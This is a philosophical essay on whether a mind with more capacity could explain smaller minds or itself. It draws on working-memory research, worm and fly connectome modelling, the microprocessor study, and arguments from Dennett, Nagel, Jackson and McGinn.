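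Writing and division of labour have a similar weakness. A notebook can hold any number of facts, but its reader takes in only a few at a time. A team can study all the parts of a machine, but someone still has to work out how the parts affect one another, usually from short reports.

### A lamp with six switches

A staircase with six floors has one lamp and a switch for it on each floor. Electricians wire such lamps so that flipping any switch changes whether the lamp is on. If the lamp is off when all the switches are down, it is on whenever an odd number of switches are up, which is true of 32 of the 2⁶ = 64 possible settings.

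This is a six-way interaction, because the effect of moving one switch up depends on the positions of the other five. If the sixth switch is up half the time, someone who records any five switches and ignores the sixth will learn nothing about whether the lamp is on, because it will be on half the time whatever the positions of those five.

Yet the lamp is easy to understand, as is the sorting machine that keeps anything with an odd number of properties. A person can walk up the stairs remembering only one word, "odd" or "even", and change it at each switch that is up. Two people can also share the job. If one checks the lower three floors and reports "odd", and the other checks the upper three and reports "even", anyone who hears both reports knows that the lamp is on.

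Now suppose someone rewires the lamp, tossing a coin for each of the 64 settings to decide whether the lamp will be on or off. The person on the lower floors can no longer sum up three switches in a word. There are eight ways to set those switches, and about nine times in ten, no two of them will have the same effect on the lamp across all positions of the switches above. The report then has to give all three positions, and so does the report from the upper floors. Whoever receives the two reports has to consider six separate facts together, although a table with 64 lines would still predict the lamp perfectly.

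Chunking and division of labour work well for the original lamp because a short summary of each half leaves out nothing that matters. The rewired lamp can't be summarized this way. A mind with enough working memory could hold the whole table at once and immediately see which switches would turn the lamp off. It would be much faster than a person with a written table but would not understand the lamp much better, because the coin tosses have no pattern to understand.

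Extra working memory would probably help most with systems that have a pattern but whose parts are hard to summarise separately. A larger mind might spot a pattern across a dozen variables that a person looking at four at a time would miss. People can sometimes find such a pattern by experiment instead. If they leave five switches of the original lamp alone and flip the sixth, the lamp changes, and after a few floors the rule is fairly obvious. Neuroscientists cannot so easily hold the rest of a brain constant while they change one part.

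### Is capacity what separates minds?

Limited evidence suggests that animals may not have much smaller working memories than we do, which would count against the idea that understanding depends mainly on the size of working memory. Carruthers (2014), in *Evolution of Working Memory*, describes a macaque that could recall the first three positions in a sequence but did no better than chance on the fourth. Horses could tell a bucket of three apples from a bucket of two, but not six from four.

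Carruthers concludes that animals' working memory limits may fall within the human range. He warns that nobody has given animals and adult humans the same direct tests, and that the macaque may have improved its performance by mentally rehearsing its movements. But if a horse can hold three or four items, its working memory is not the main reason it can't understand a staircase lamp. Humans also have language and a far larger stock of concepts, which let them pack much more into each chunk.

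People with more working memory tend to reason better. Carruthers writes that differences in working memory account for most, if not all, of the differences in fluid intelligence, the general ability to solve unfamiliar problems. The title of *Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* states the opposite view. Even if Carruthers is right, we can infer little about a mind that could hold thousands of items, because people's capacities differ by only a few.

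### What one head holds and what a field knows

In the blog post *If we already understood the brain, would we even know it?*, Tal Yarkoni thinks that neuroscientists confuse what they can each hold in their heads with what their field knows. If we know only 0.1% of what there is to know about the brain, he says, we would have to increase our knowledge a thousandfold to learn the rest. That would take 200 years at 3.5% growth a year, a rate he finds plausible. But he thinks no unaided human could absorb the result. Neuroscientists would keep asking questions that could already be answered from published research, because none of them could combine the findings.

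His example is the default mode network, a group of brain regions that become more active when people lie in a scanner with nothing to do. Researchers know that the network is active when people remember their past, imagine their future and think about themselves. Most would still say that we don't understand what it does, because they want a single function that explains all three.

Yarkoni suspects there isn't one. He compares the network to general intelligence. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists have long looked for a single cause. But if every test draws on many separate abilities, the scores will rise and fall together even without a single cause.

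This example doesn't fit his complaint about small heads very well. Extra working memory would help someone take in an answer too long for the rest of us, but it would not give the default mode network a single function if it doesn't have one. At most, a larger mind might see sooner that the question was a bad one.

We can also doubt whether a field knows something that none of its members know. Suppose one laboratory finds that A causes B, and another finds that B causes C. The journals contain what someone would need to conclude that A causes C. But until somebody puts the two findings together, nobody has checked whether both laboratories meant the same thing by B.

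### A network that understands itself

Yarkoni ends his post with an imaginary conversation set in the late 23rd century. An artificial intelligence called D'ANN, a distant descendant of today's neural networks, tries to explain to Dan, a 21st-century neuroscientist, how its brain works. D'ANN begins by saying that its brain works on fairly similar principles to networks from around 2020, but that it has thousands of layers instead of 25, has specialised parts, and can grow new pieces where the pressure to learn is strongest.

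Dan says this is interesting, but he wants the theory, the core principles that make D'ANN smart. D'ANN replies that it has just been telling him the theory. Dan gets excited when D'ANN mentions an "epiphany" that gave its kind fluent language, but D'ANN can only compare the process, badly, to a controlled form of the kindling that scientists study in epilepsy.

Finally, D'ANN tells Dan that there are no core principles of the kind he has in mind. To see why the engineering principles matter and how they constrain one another, he would have to hold several thousand pieces of information in mind at once. D'ANN offers him a rough approximation, starting with half an hour of background followed by six or seven years of a special mathematics for "low-dimensional agents". The exchange continues until Dan gets bored, gives up or dies.

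In this story the larger mind understands itself, contrary to the second half of the asymmetry claim, and we don't understand it. In the notation we used for Pugh's saying, *u*(*L*) is at least *L*. The story is fiction, so it can't show that a larger mind would understand itself, but it describes how one might. D'ANN and its kind rewrote themselves, ran into constraints they hadn't expected, and often had to restore themselves from an earlier state. They learned about their own minds much as engineers learn about engines, by changing things and seeing what went wrong.

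Dan does have part of what Hayek called an explanation of the principle, because he knows that D'ANN is a very deep network that grows in response to what it learns. But he still can't see why such a network should be intelligent. The story leaves it unclear whether this is because his working memory is too small or because he insists on a simple theory where none exists.

### Could Dan catch up?

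In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), the physicist David Deutsch argues that humans are "universal explainers", able to understand anything that any being can understand. His argument is partly based on computing. A universal computer can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory, and Deutsch thinks that human brains are universal in this sense. On this view, a cleverer being's hardware could give it only more speed and memory, and we can increase our own with paper and machines.

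He also argues that if part of the world were beyond all explanation, its effects on the rest would be inexplicable too, and that believing in such a thing is like believing in the supernatural. This is an argument against things that no mind could explain, but it leaves open whether larger minds could explain things that we can't. Cognitive closure, McGinn's term for our supposed inability to form certain concepts, is a limit of this second kind.

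The argument from computing applies to larger minds, but a mind can carry out a computation without understanding it. With enough paper and enough centuries, a clerk could work through every step of D'ANN's thinking by hand and understand none of it. Deutsch's view also depends on people being able to invent whatever concepts an explanation requires. The history of science gives this some support, since our ancestors had no need to understand stars or atoms, yet we have explained a good deal about both.

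Even if Deutsch is right about what is possible in principle, a human life may be too short to do it. Suppose Dan needs to relate 4,000 pieces of information on paper. They form 7,998,000 pairs. If he spends ten seconds on each pair, eight hours a day, every day, he will finish in about seven and a half years, not much longer than D'ANN's course. But if what matters is how the pieces interact three at a time, there are about 10.7 billion combinations, and the job will take him about 10,000 years. Ten thousand colleagues could do it in a year, but each would see only a ten-thousandth of the combinations.

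Deutsch could reply that nobody understands anything by going through every combination. Newton's law of gravity covers every pair of bodies in a single line, and a good theory of D'ANN might do the same for its 4,000 pieces. This is a strong reply if such a theory exists. But universality guarantees only that people could follow an explanation given enough time, and some explanations may have no version short enough for a human life.

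A computer could run through the 10.7 billion combinations and answer Dan's questions about them. He might then be able to say what would happen if any part of D'ANN were different, as long as he could stop to consult the machine. Whether he would understand D'ANN depends on whether understanding requires seeing the dependencies together or only being able to look each one up when it matters.

If Deutsch is right, the asymmetry claim is false in principle, because a larger mind could understand itself and so could we. The claim might still be true of what a mind can do in a lifetime. A larger mind might take an afternoon to understand a human brain and 10,000 years to understand its own, unless, like D'ANN, it had found a quicker way to study itself.

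## Do larger minds find smaller ones fully explicable?

We can't ask a larger mind how well it understands us, but humans have larger minds than most animals. If much greater capacity were enough to explain a smaller mind completely, we should have explained the simplest animals long ago.

### A worm with 302 neurons

Nobody can yet explain everything the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* does, although the adults that researchers usually study have only 302 neurons and a wiring diagram of them has been available since 1986. John White and colleagues made the diagram by tracing the connections through electron microscope images.

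Researchers have explained some of the worm's behaviours well. An MIT article reposted on SoylentNews describes a 2026 study of how the worm turns towards smells it likes and away from smells it doesn't. Talya Kramer and colleagues followed ten neurons and worked out which ones detect the smell, plan the turn, put the worm into reverse and carry out the turn. A chemical called tyramine changes what some of these neurons do once the worm is reversing, and removing it largely disrupted the sequence. But the study covers only one of the worm's many behaviours. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026), a review of brain models, describes an integrated simulation of the worm's brain, body and surroundings as a model of one kind of behaviour, and warns against treating it as a complete copy of the nervous system.

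The wiring diagram is a poor guide to which neurons affect which. For *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans* (2023), Randi, Sharma and colleagues bred worms whose neurons fire when light hits them and glow more brightly when active. They held 113 worms still under a microscope, activated one neuron every 30 seconds, and recorded which others responded. This gave them data on 23,433 pairs of neurons, about two-thirds of the possible pairs in the worm's head. In 1,310 of those pairs, or 6%, the second neuron responded to the first reliably enough to pass a strict statistical test.

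Because a signal can reach a neuron by many indirect routes, they then simulated the same experiment using the wiring diagram. Pairs with strong predicted responses did tend to respond more strongly, but overall the predictions fit the measurements worse than simply using the average response for every pair. The researchers next adjusted the strength of each connection in the simulation, and whether it excited or inhibited, to best match the data. The fit improved but was still poor.

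One reason is that neurons also release chemicals called neuropeptides, which drift through the surrounding tissue and can affect neurons that have no connection to the sender. The neuron RID has only a few weak outgoing connections, yet many neurons responded when Randi and colleagues activated it. When they repeated the experiment in mutant worms that cannot release neuropeptides normally, three types of neuron that usually respond strongly to RID responded weakly or not at all.

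Some of the mismatch may come from the simulation, which had to assume, for example, how fast neurons react. The worms were also immobile and belonged to a strain less active than normal. But the simulation does not affect the finding about RID or the finding that many directly connected neurons showed no sign of affecting each other.

The atlas also leaves out what happens when several neurons act together, because the researchers activated them one at a time. There are 1,089,836 ways to choose three of the 188 neurons in the worm's head. At one trial every 30 seconds, it would take more than a year to try each combination once. Each recording lasted at most 40 minutes, so the experiment would need over 13,000 worms.

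### What a fly's wiring predicts

*Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah et al., 2024) maps 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million connections in the brain of one female fruit fly. A simple model based on this diagram has predicted well, although the worm's example might lead us to expect it to predict very little.

In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) modeled every neuron in the same basic way. Signals from other neurons raise or lower a neuron's voltage in proportion to the number of connections between them, and the voltage then leaks away. If it reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and resets. They took almost every number in the model from earlier work, and chose only how much one connection changes the voltage.

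The researchers used the model to predict which of 106 types of neuron would make a fly extend its proboscis, the tube it feeds through, then activated each type in real flies. The model predicted that 11 types would work, and ten did. Of the 95 types it predicted would not work, four did. Its predictions were correct for 101 of the 106 types. A model that always predicted "no" would have been correct for 92, but would have found none of the types that worked. When the researchers shuffled the strengths of the model's connections, sugar-sensing neurons activated a key feeding neuron in only one simulation out of 100, compared with every simulation that used the real strengths.

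Of the 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues tested, 91% were correct, or 84% without the 106 types. Researchers had thought that a certain group of taste neurons attracted flies to food, but the model correctly predicted that these neurons would suppress feeding.

The model's failures are informative too. A neuron type called Phantom makes real flies extend the proboscis but does nothing in the model. Phantom inhibits other neurons, and every neuron in the model is silent until excited, so inhibiting one has no effect. In a real fly, Phantom may work by silencing a neuron that suppresses the feeding circuit. The model also failed to reproduce the importance of another type, Usnea, which seems to rely on neuropeptides.

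Newer work covers more of the fly and finds more gaps. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, used the same simple neurons to model a fly's brain and nerve cord together, 172,433 neurons in all. They tested 15 pathways whose function biologists already knew, and seven behaved as expected. In the escape pathway, the signal reached the neuron that triggers the jump but not the motor neuron after it. Real flies have an electrical junction between the two that the wiring diagram leaves out. When the researchers added one by hand, the signal got through.

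Minnick and colleagues also put the model in a simulated body. It reached 95% of the odour sources in a set of arenas, while a version with scrambled connections reached 18%. Yet the model's steering neurons turned the simulated fly the wrong way. Each odour also activated 68% of the cells that represent smells, compared with 5–10% in real flies, until the researchers cut one class of connections to 15% of their original strength.

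Adjustments like this can mislead, because a modeller can often find settings that make the real wiring look good. *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (Liu, 2026) compared real and shuffled wiring in a model of how flies learn about odours. The real wiring performed better when Liu tuned each version separately, but the shuffled wiring performed better by about the same margin when Liu allowed only settings consistent with recordings from flies. At the most realistic value of one crucial setting, the model with the real wiring could not learn at all. Flies do learn, so the model must be missing something. Other conclusions, including one about the circuit that tracks which way a fly is facing, held up however Liu tuned the models.

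*FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) examined 50 models of fly vision that all had the same wiring and had learned the same task. Silencing the cells that detect motion nearly eliminated the tested ability in 40 of the models but not in the other ten, so the wiring and the task together did not determine how the models worked. Dhawan cites a 2025 study by Beiran and Litwin-Kumar, who found that recordings from a few well-chosen neurons can resolve what the wiring leaves undetermined.

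A lifelike simulation is weak evidence that anyone understands the animal. In *The digital sphinx*, Tuthill and colleagues (2026) connected a model of a worm's nervous system to a simulated fly body and trained an artificial network to translate between them. The hybrid walked much like a fly, but the researchers learned nothing about flies or worms from it.

### How much do we know about chimpanzees?

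Humans have far more neurons than worms or flies, but our working memory is hard to compare with theirs. Chimpanzees allow a closer comparison. Read, Manrique and Walker (2021) estimate in *On the working memory of humans and great apes* that chimpanzees can hold one to three items in working memory, compared with five to nine for humans. They think an adult chimpanzee performs about as well as a child of four or five.

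These figures are open to doubt. The human range comes from Miller, and Cowan's lower estimate of about four would cut our advantage to roughly two to one. The chimpanzee figure comes from Read, who first inferred it from how well chimpanzees crack nuts, which involves coordinating a nut, an anvil and a hammer. Other evidence seems to favour chimpanzees. A young chimpanzee called Ayumu beat university students at remembering where numerals had flashed on a screen, although people later did about as well after practising the task.

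Whatever the exact ratio, we have not explained chimpanzee minds. Researchers still disagree about what chimpanzees can do, which they would need to know before explaining how chimpanzee brains do it. In an experiment that Brian Hare and colleagues published in 2000, a low-ranking chimpanzee competing with a dominant one for food preferred food that a barrier hid from its rival. It may have known what its rival could see, or it may have learned to avoid any food that a dominant chimpanzee was facing, without understanding that others see.

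Researchers later tried to exclude such simple rules. In 2016, Christopher Krupenye and colleagues showed apes films of a person looking for something that had moved while the person was away. The apes tended to look where the person would wrongly expect to find it. This suggests that apes can track false beliefs, but some psychologists still prefer an explanation based on learned rules. Read and colleagues say only that apes "perhaps" attribute beliefs to humans.

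Biologists also have no complete wiring diagram of a chimpanzee brain, and for ethical reasons they can't switch its neurons on and off as they do in worms. So although we can often guess what a chimpanzee wants more easily than what a worm is about to do, we know much less about how the chimpanzee's brain produces its behaviour.

### A chip that engineers already understood

We lack a good deal of data on all three animals, so we might expect to understand a system fully if we could record everything in it and change any part at will. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested this by applying neuroscience methods to the MOS 6502, the chip in the Apple I computer. Engineers designed the chip, and Jonas told Science News, in *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, that "we understand it on every level".

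The chip has 3,510 transistors, which act as tiny switches. Jonas and Kording simulated it running three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, which they treated as its "behaviours". They first disabled each transistor in turn to see what stopped working, much as neuroscientists study what people can no longer do after damage to part of the brain. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Each of the other 385 affected only some of the games.

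Some transistors were essential to Donkey Kong alone. Each helps with an elementary operation, such as adding two digits, that this game happened to need and the others didn't. If researchers found such a group in a brain, they might be tempted to call it the Donkey Kong area, even though these transistors have nothing to do with gorillas or barrels.

Recording the transistors' activity was no more revealing. Some transistors' activity varied with the brightness of the last dot drawn on the screen, although they played no direct part in controlling it. A statistical method for finding patterns across all the transistors picked up the chip's clock and the signal for reading and writing memory. Jonas and Kording could recognise these only because they already knew the chip had them.

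The methods did not reveal how the chip is organised. Groups of transistors form logic gates, whose output follows a simple rule such as "on if both inputs are on". Gates form larger units that add or store numbers, and those units carry out a program's instructions. Someone who knows this can explain the chip without mentioning most of its transistors.

Jonas and Kording concluded that current methods might fail to explain a brain no matter how much data we had. They acknowledge that they used these methods naively, and a careful scientist would combine them more cleverly. Brains may also be easier to explain than chips in some ways. For example, many neurons often do similar jobs, so recording from some of them can reveal something about the rest. But a chip divides neatly into units, and Stanford University's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* points out that nobody knows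 what the corresponding units of a brain are, or whether it has any.

*Neuroscience Needs Behavior* draws a different lesson. It asks whether we can work out what governs behaviour by examining the parts that produce it, and cites the chip as a case where intervening on the parts did not explain how the whole worked. Someone who started with the games the chip runs would at least know that it has to keep score, and could look for the part that adds.

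### What would perfect data change?

Suppose a larger mind had perfect data about a human brain, including every connection's strength, every neuropeptide and the properties of every neuron. It would have what researchers lack when they model worms and flies. The review *Connectomes* explains that researchers today can copy an animal's wiring in a simulation but have to assume how its neurons behave. A map of the connections was nearly enough for the simulated chip to run its games because transistors behave much alike, whereas neurons vary much more.

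A record of everything a brain had ever done would not be enough to explain it fully. If two neurons always fire together, the record cannot show whether one causes the other to fire or a third causes both. The larger mind would have to intervene, or know the brain's physical make-up well enough to simulate an intervention. With that knowledge, it could test the worm's million three-neuron combinations in simulation, and do the same for us on a much larger scale.

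Even with all the data and complete control, a larger mind would still have to find the right level of description, as Jonas and Kording had to when they studied a microprocessor. A large working memory might help here, because a mind that could relate 20 transistors at once might see straight away that together they added two digits.

But first it would have to find the right 20. There are about 3 × 10⁵² ways to choose 20 transistors from 3,510, so it couldn't try them all. It would do better to look for groups of transistors with many connections to each other, or to ask what jobs the chip needed to do. Human engineers can do both. If the brain has no such units, as Yarkoni's story of D'ANN suggests for artificial networks, the larger mind would have a more lasting advantage, because it could keep many interacting parts in mind without grouping them first.

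Hayek's measure of complexity implies that we should fail to explain even the worm. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons. If each could only be on or off, the brain would have enough possible states to tell apart all the possible sorting machines with 36 detectors, but not all those with 37. By that measure, a worm with 302 neurons would be far beyond us. But we can explain the real worm without telling apart every possible one, and researchers can already name specific things they need, including better measurements of how neurons affect one another and ways to activate several at a time. Our failure to explain the worm is therefore weak evidence that a larger mind could not explain us, though it does show that greater capacity is not enough without the right data.

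### Finding a mind simple

Most people would probably call a worm's mind simple, even though nobody can fully explain it. Psychologists have found that people are poor judges of how much they can explain.

In *The misunderstood limits of folk science* (2002), Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate, from one to seven, how well they understood devices such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how some of the devices worked and rated their understanding again. Next they answered a question that required real understanding, such as how a helicopter changes from hovering to flying forwards, gave another rating, and read an expert's explanation.

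People's ratings of how well they understood the devices fell after they tried to explain them. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth. People also overrated their understanding of natural phenomena such as tides. But their ratings fell much less for facts, such as the capitals of countries, and hardly at all for the plots of films or for procedures such as baking biscuits. The illusion was therefore not just general overconfidence.

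The illusion was strongest for devices with many visible parts relative to hidden ones. Rozenblit and Keil suggest that people who can see how something works while looking at it believe they could explain it from memory. They may also mistake knowing what a part is for, such as keeping a door shut, for knowing how it does it. People could easily make the same mistakes about the worm, because its body is transparent, all its neurons have names, and it is easy to say that one neuron is "for" turning.

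People also overrate how well they understand each other. In *You Don't Know Me, But I Know You* (2001), Emily Pronin, Justin Kruger and colleagues reported six studies of what they called the illusion of asymmetric insight. Participants generally thought they knew their friends better than their friends knew them. College roommates also believed they knew themselves better than their roommates knew themselves.

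In another study, participants filled in the missing letters of incomplete words. They thought their own answers revealed little about them, but were more willing to draw conclusions about other people from those people's answers. Pronin and colleagues suggest that people look for their own true selves in their private thoughts and feelings, but look for other people's in their behavior. Members of groups showed the same bias, believing that their side understood the other side better than the other way around.

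If two roommates each think they know the other better than the other knows them, at least one is wrong. A larger mind might be right to think it understood us better than we understood it, but that could be true even if it understood very little about us. Nobody knows whether such a mind would share these illusions, which psychologists have mostly studied in American students.

Rozenblit and Keil's method would still be a reasonable test. A larger mind that called us simple could write out, step by step, how a human brain produces one particular thought. We might not be able to follow the explanation, but we could ask what would happen if one step were different, and in some cases test the answer by experiment.

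## If a being could predict everything we do, would it understand us?

Suppose a larger mind had all the data about us that researchers lack about the worm, and could predict everything any human would ever do. The philosopher Robert Nozick imagined beings like this as an objection to Daniel Dennett's theory of belief.

Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, describes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. A person who takes the physical stance works from what the thing is made of, like a cook who knows what will happen to a pot left on the burner. A person who takes the design stance assumes that the thing will do what it was designed to do. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it has a spring or a battery. A person who takes the intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want, and expects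 it to act accordingly. Dennett holds that to have beliefs is simply to be something whose behaviour can be predicted reliably and in detail from the intentional stance.

### The Martians and the stockbroker

Nozick's beings are Martians who find us as simple as clever engineers find thermostats. They predict our behavior by physics alone. They see Wall Street as clouds of particles rather than brokers and bids, yet they can predict days in advance what closing figure the Dow Jones ticker will print. An engineer can explain a thermostat without assuming it thinks the room is cold. If the Martians can explain us in the same way, our beliefs seem to exist only for observers who aren't clever enough to explain us without them.

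Dennett replied that Martians who saw only particles would be missing something real. Suppose they watch a stockbroker telephone an order for 500 shares of General Motors, and predict exactly how his fingers will move and his vocal cords vibrate. The market would have gone on in the same way if he had dialled with the other hand or used different words, or if another broker had placed the order. The Martians would miss that countless different movements could have placed the same order. Similarly, Dennett says, nobody understands a car engine until they realise that many different devices could do the spark plug's job.

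The Martians have a partial defence, because they could also use their physics to work out that the market would have closed at the same figure if the broker had used his left hand or had a sore throat. In that sense they have all the facts. But nothing in the physics would lead them to group a hoarse phone call with a written note, and only someone who has the idea of an order can say briefly what the two have in common. The Martians are like someone who can look up each of the 20-detector sorting machine's million verdicts but hasn't noticed that it keeps anything with an odd number of properties.

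Dennett also imagines a contest in which a Martian and a human predict what will happen after Mrs Gardner answers her telephone. The caller says he will be home within the hour and is bringing the boss to dinner, and she asks him to bring a bottle of wine. The human predicts that a car will soon stop in the drive and that two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian predicts the same, but only after calculating, among much else, that the car will slow down at a junction five miles away and so avoid a collision. The human knows nothing about the junction, so the human's success looks like magic to the Martian.

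Dennett admits that this story is flawed, because a Martian who competes against a human is already treating her as someone with beliefs, and would presumably see beliefs in everyone else too. He concludes that the Martians might overlook our beliefs but couldn't lack the concept of belief, because any beings that observe, theorise and communicate must see themselves as having beliefs. A larger mind could therefore see the patterns in our behaviour as well as the particles, and Nozick's example gives no reason to think it wouldn't.

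Dennett's point also suggests how a larger mind might wrongly conclude that it understands us but not itself. He thinks that intelligent beings can take the physical stance towards themselves, but can't give up the intentional stance. A larger mind might know our thinking only as a mechanism and its own only as beliefs and reasons. It might then think it understands us better than itself, when it only knows different things about each. It could reduce the difference by asking us what we believe and having a colleague examine its brain.

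Even a being that used both stances might be unable to answer some questions about us. Dennett thinks that when people deceive themselves or hold contradictory beliefs, there may be no fact about exactly what they believe. Suppose a man says his business is sound but quietly moves his savings out of it. If Dennett is right, a larger mind might know everything about this man and still be unable to say whether he believes the business is sound, because there would be nothing more to know.

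### Bats and Mary

Now suppose the larger mind sees both the particles and the patterns. It knows that Mrs Gardner wants wine with dinner and can predict what she will say when she tastes it, but it may still not know how the wine tastes to her.

Nagel, in *What is it Like to be a Bat?* (1974), gives a reason to think that such a being might never know what it is like to be us. He chose bats because their senses are very different from ours, but few people doubt that they have experiences, since they are mammals. People are less sure about wasps and flounders. We can imagine hanging upside down all day and catching insects in our mouths, but this tells us only what it would be like for *us* to behave like a bat. Studying the bat's brain doesn't seem to help, because scientists make their descriptions objective by leaving out whatever depends on a particular point of view, and what an experience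 is like depends on the point of view of the creature that has it.

Nagel thought that we don't yet understand how experiences could be physical, but he did not conclude that they aren't. He pointed out that intelligent bats or Martians might be equally unable to imagine being human, and would be wrong to conclude that there is nothing it is like to be human.

On Nagel's view, whether a mind can understand us depends on which experiences it can have and has little to do with its size. A larger mind with a nose and tongue like ours might know how the wine tastes, but one that had never tasted anything might not, however much it could hold in working memory.

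The Australian philosopher Frank Jackson went further in *Epiphenomenal Qualia* (1982). He imagined a brilliant scientist called Mary who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room and has learned about the world from a black-and-white television. She knows every physical fact about colour vision, including how light affects the eye and what makes people call tomatoes red. Then she leaves the room and sees colours for the first time. Jackson argued as follows:

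1. Before she leaves, Mary knows every physical fact about colour vision.
2. When she sees red, she learns a new fact about colour vision.
3. So some facts about colour vision are not physical facts.

Physicalists, who believe that everything is physical, usually reject the second step. The philosophers Laurence Nemirow and David Lewis thought that Mary gains the ability to imagine red, remember it and recognise it at a glance, but learns no new facts. Similarly, someone who has read everything about bicycles still has to learn to ride one.

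Other physicalists think Mary learns an old fact in a new way. A reader may know that Mark Twain wrote *Huckleberry Finn* and still be surprised to hear that Samuel Clemens did, although Twain and Clemens were the same man. In their view, Mary already knew about the brain state people are in when they see red, but now that she is in it herself, she can think of it as "this".

In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), Dennett denied that Mary would learn anything. He imagined her captors trying to trick her by showing her a bright blue banana. She isn't fooled, because she knows exactly how blue and yellow things would affect her nervous system, and she notices which effect the banana is having. Dennett thought we find Jackson's story convincing because we picture Mary knowing a great deal, when she is supposed to know everything physical. But Mary might work out from her reactions that the banana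 is blue without having known beforehand what blue would look like, so the example doesn't settle whether she learns something.

Jackson later gave up the argument and became a physicalist. But philosophers still disagree about what Mary learns, and the answer affects whether a larger mind could fully explain us.

| What happens when Mary sees red | What a larger mind could learn about us from physical facts alone |
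|---|---|
| She learns a new fact | Everything we do, but not what our experiences are like |
| She gains only new abilities | Every fact about us, though it might be unable to imagine our experiences |
| She learns an old fact in a new way | Every fact about us, though it might be unable to think of some of them as we do |
| She learns nothing | Every fact about us, including what our experiences are like |

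A larger mind with complete physical knowledge would fail to explain something about us only if Mary learns a new fact. In that case, more working memory would not help, because Mary's problem is not that she has too many facts to hold in mind.

### McGinn's missing property

After Mary leaves the room, she knows both how the brain responds to red and what red looks like. She may still not see why that response should feel like anything. McGinn thinks humans will never understand why it does.

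His argument relies on cognitive closure. In *Can We Solve the Mind—Body Problem?* (1989), McGinn defines a type of mind as cognitively closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts can never give it a concept of that property. Monkeys, for example, are presumably closed to the property of being an electron.

McGinn first argues that the brain must have some natural property, which he calls P, that explains consciousness. He thinks so because brain states cause conscious states, and he doesn't believe this happens by miracle. We think the same way about life. Living things came from lifeless matter, so there must be a natural explanation of how this happened, whether or not anyone can find it.

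We know our own experiences directly, but we can't find P by introspection because it doesn't reveal how those experiences depend on the brain. However closely people attend to a toothache, they won't discover that they have neurons. McGinn thinks that analysing the concept of pain wouldn't help either, just as nobody could work out how life arises from matter by reflecting on the word "life".

Looking into a living brain doesn't show us its owner's experiences, and McGinn argues that it couldn't show us P either. Our senses present things as laid out in space, and he thinks no arrangement of things in space could make it clear why a brain is conscious. He invites readers to imagine something they could perceive in a brain that would remove the mystery, and predicts that they will fail.

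Scientists often discover things they can't perceive, so McGinn also has to show that we couldn't infer P from what we observe. He suggests that we form concepts of unobservable things by extending our concepts of observable ones. We think of a molecule, for example, as something like the objects we can see, but much smaller. If we extend our concepts of what we see in the brain, we only get more concepts of the same kind, which don't help explain consciousness. He adds that physical observations of the brain call only for physical explanations. We never have to mention consciousness to explain them, so we never have to mention whatever explains it.

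McGinn concludes that humans cannot grasp P, the property of the brain that explains consciousness, although P itself may be nothing special. Consciousness seems to have evolved long before language, so the theory that explains it may be simpler than many theories we already understand. He writes that it is "not the size of the problem but its type" that makes it so hard for us.

### A different kind of mind

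Armadillos can't understand arithmetic but humans can, so that limit depends on the kind of mind. McGinn is unsure whether the same is true of consciousness. A mind that thought about brains and experiences the way we think about numbers, without relying on perception or introspection, might easily solve the problem of consciousness. He suggests we might think of God's mind like this. But if every possible mind has to get its concepts from perception and introspection, no mind can solve the problem, and McGinn says this would not surprise him.

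Either way, a larger mind of our kind would be no better off. McGinn remarks in a footnote that our descendants could have frontal lobes of any size and still be stumped if they formed concepts of the world as we do. A mind that could hold thousands of items at once could relate many more of its concepts to each other, but it would still lack the concept it needed.

McGinn's argument therefore treats the larger mind's consciousness and ours alike, and doesn't support the asymmetry claim.

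Another of McGinn's arguments suggests the opposite asymmetry. A theory that fully explained how a bat's brain produces its experiences would have to refer to those experiences, so McGinn thinks anyone who understood the theory would know what they are like. Since we can't know this, we can't understand the theory. He says that even if we could explain our own consciousness, we couldn't explain that of bats and Martians. By the same reasoning, a larger mind whose experiences were very different from ours might be able to explain its own consciousness but not ours.

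This argument may set too high a standard for a theory. A person blind from birth can learn how the eye and brain distinguish red from green, and may understand it better than most sighted people. McGinn would reply that they still don't know why seeing red feels as it does. But it isn't obvious that they would need to see red to understand an explanation, if somebody found one.

### An answer that never feels right

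In a review of McGinn's work, Dennett objected that anyone who makes claims about the outer limits of our powers should at least look at the new concepts science has made available. Vlerick and Boudry (2017) quote this with approval in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*. McGinn had partly answered the objection in 1989, when he wrote that the microscopic processes discovered in the brain seemed no closer to consciousness than the brain features anyone can see. But this describes only how things looked at the time, while his claim covers everything science could ever discover.

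Vlerick and Boudry object that McGinn confuses two kinds of closure. People are psychologically closed to a theory if they can never grasp it intuitively. They are representationally closed to a property if they can never produce a true theory of it. Quantum mechanics describes very accurately how particles behave, although perhaps nobody can picture how a particle could be in two places at once. Conversely, the theory that the sun goes round the earth was easy to grasp but false. Vlerick and Boudry think McGinn has shown at most that the true theory of consciousness would never make intuitive sense to us.

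They are right about one step of McGinn's argument. If we can't imagine anything in the brain that would remove the mystery, this may show only what we find intelligible. But McGinn also uses his account of how scientists form concepts to argue that we could never reach the true theory, whether or not it would make sense to us.

That account seems too strict. The quantum state of a particle is not a smaller version of anything physicists had seen. McGinn could reply that physicists needed the concept to explain their observations, whereas nothing we see in a brain requires us to mention P. But researchers also have people's reports of their experiences, and can look for a theory that connects these reports with brain activity.

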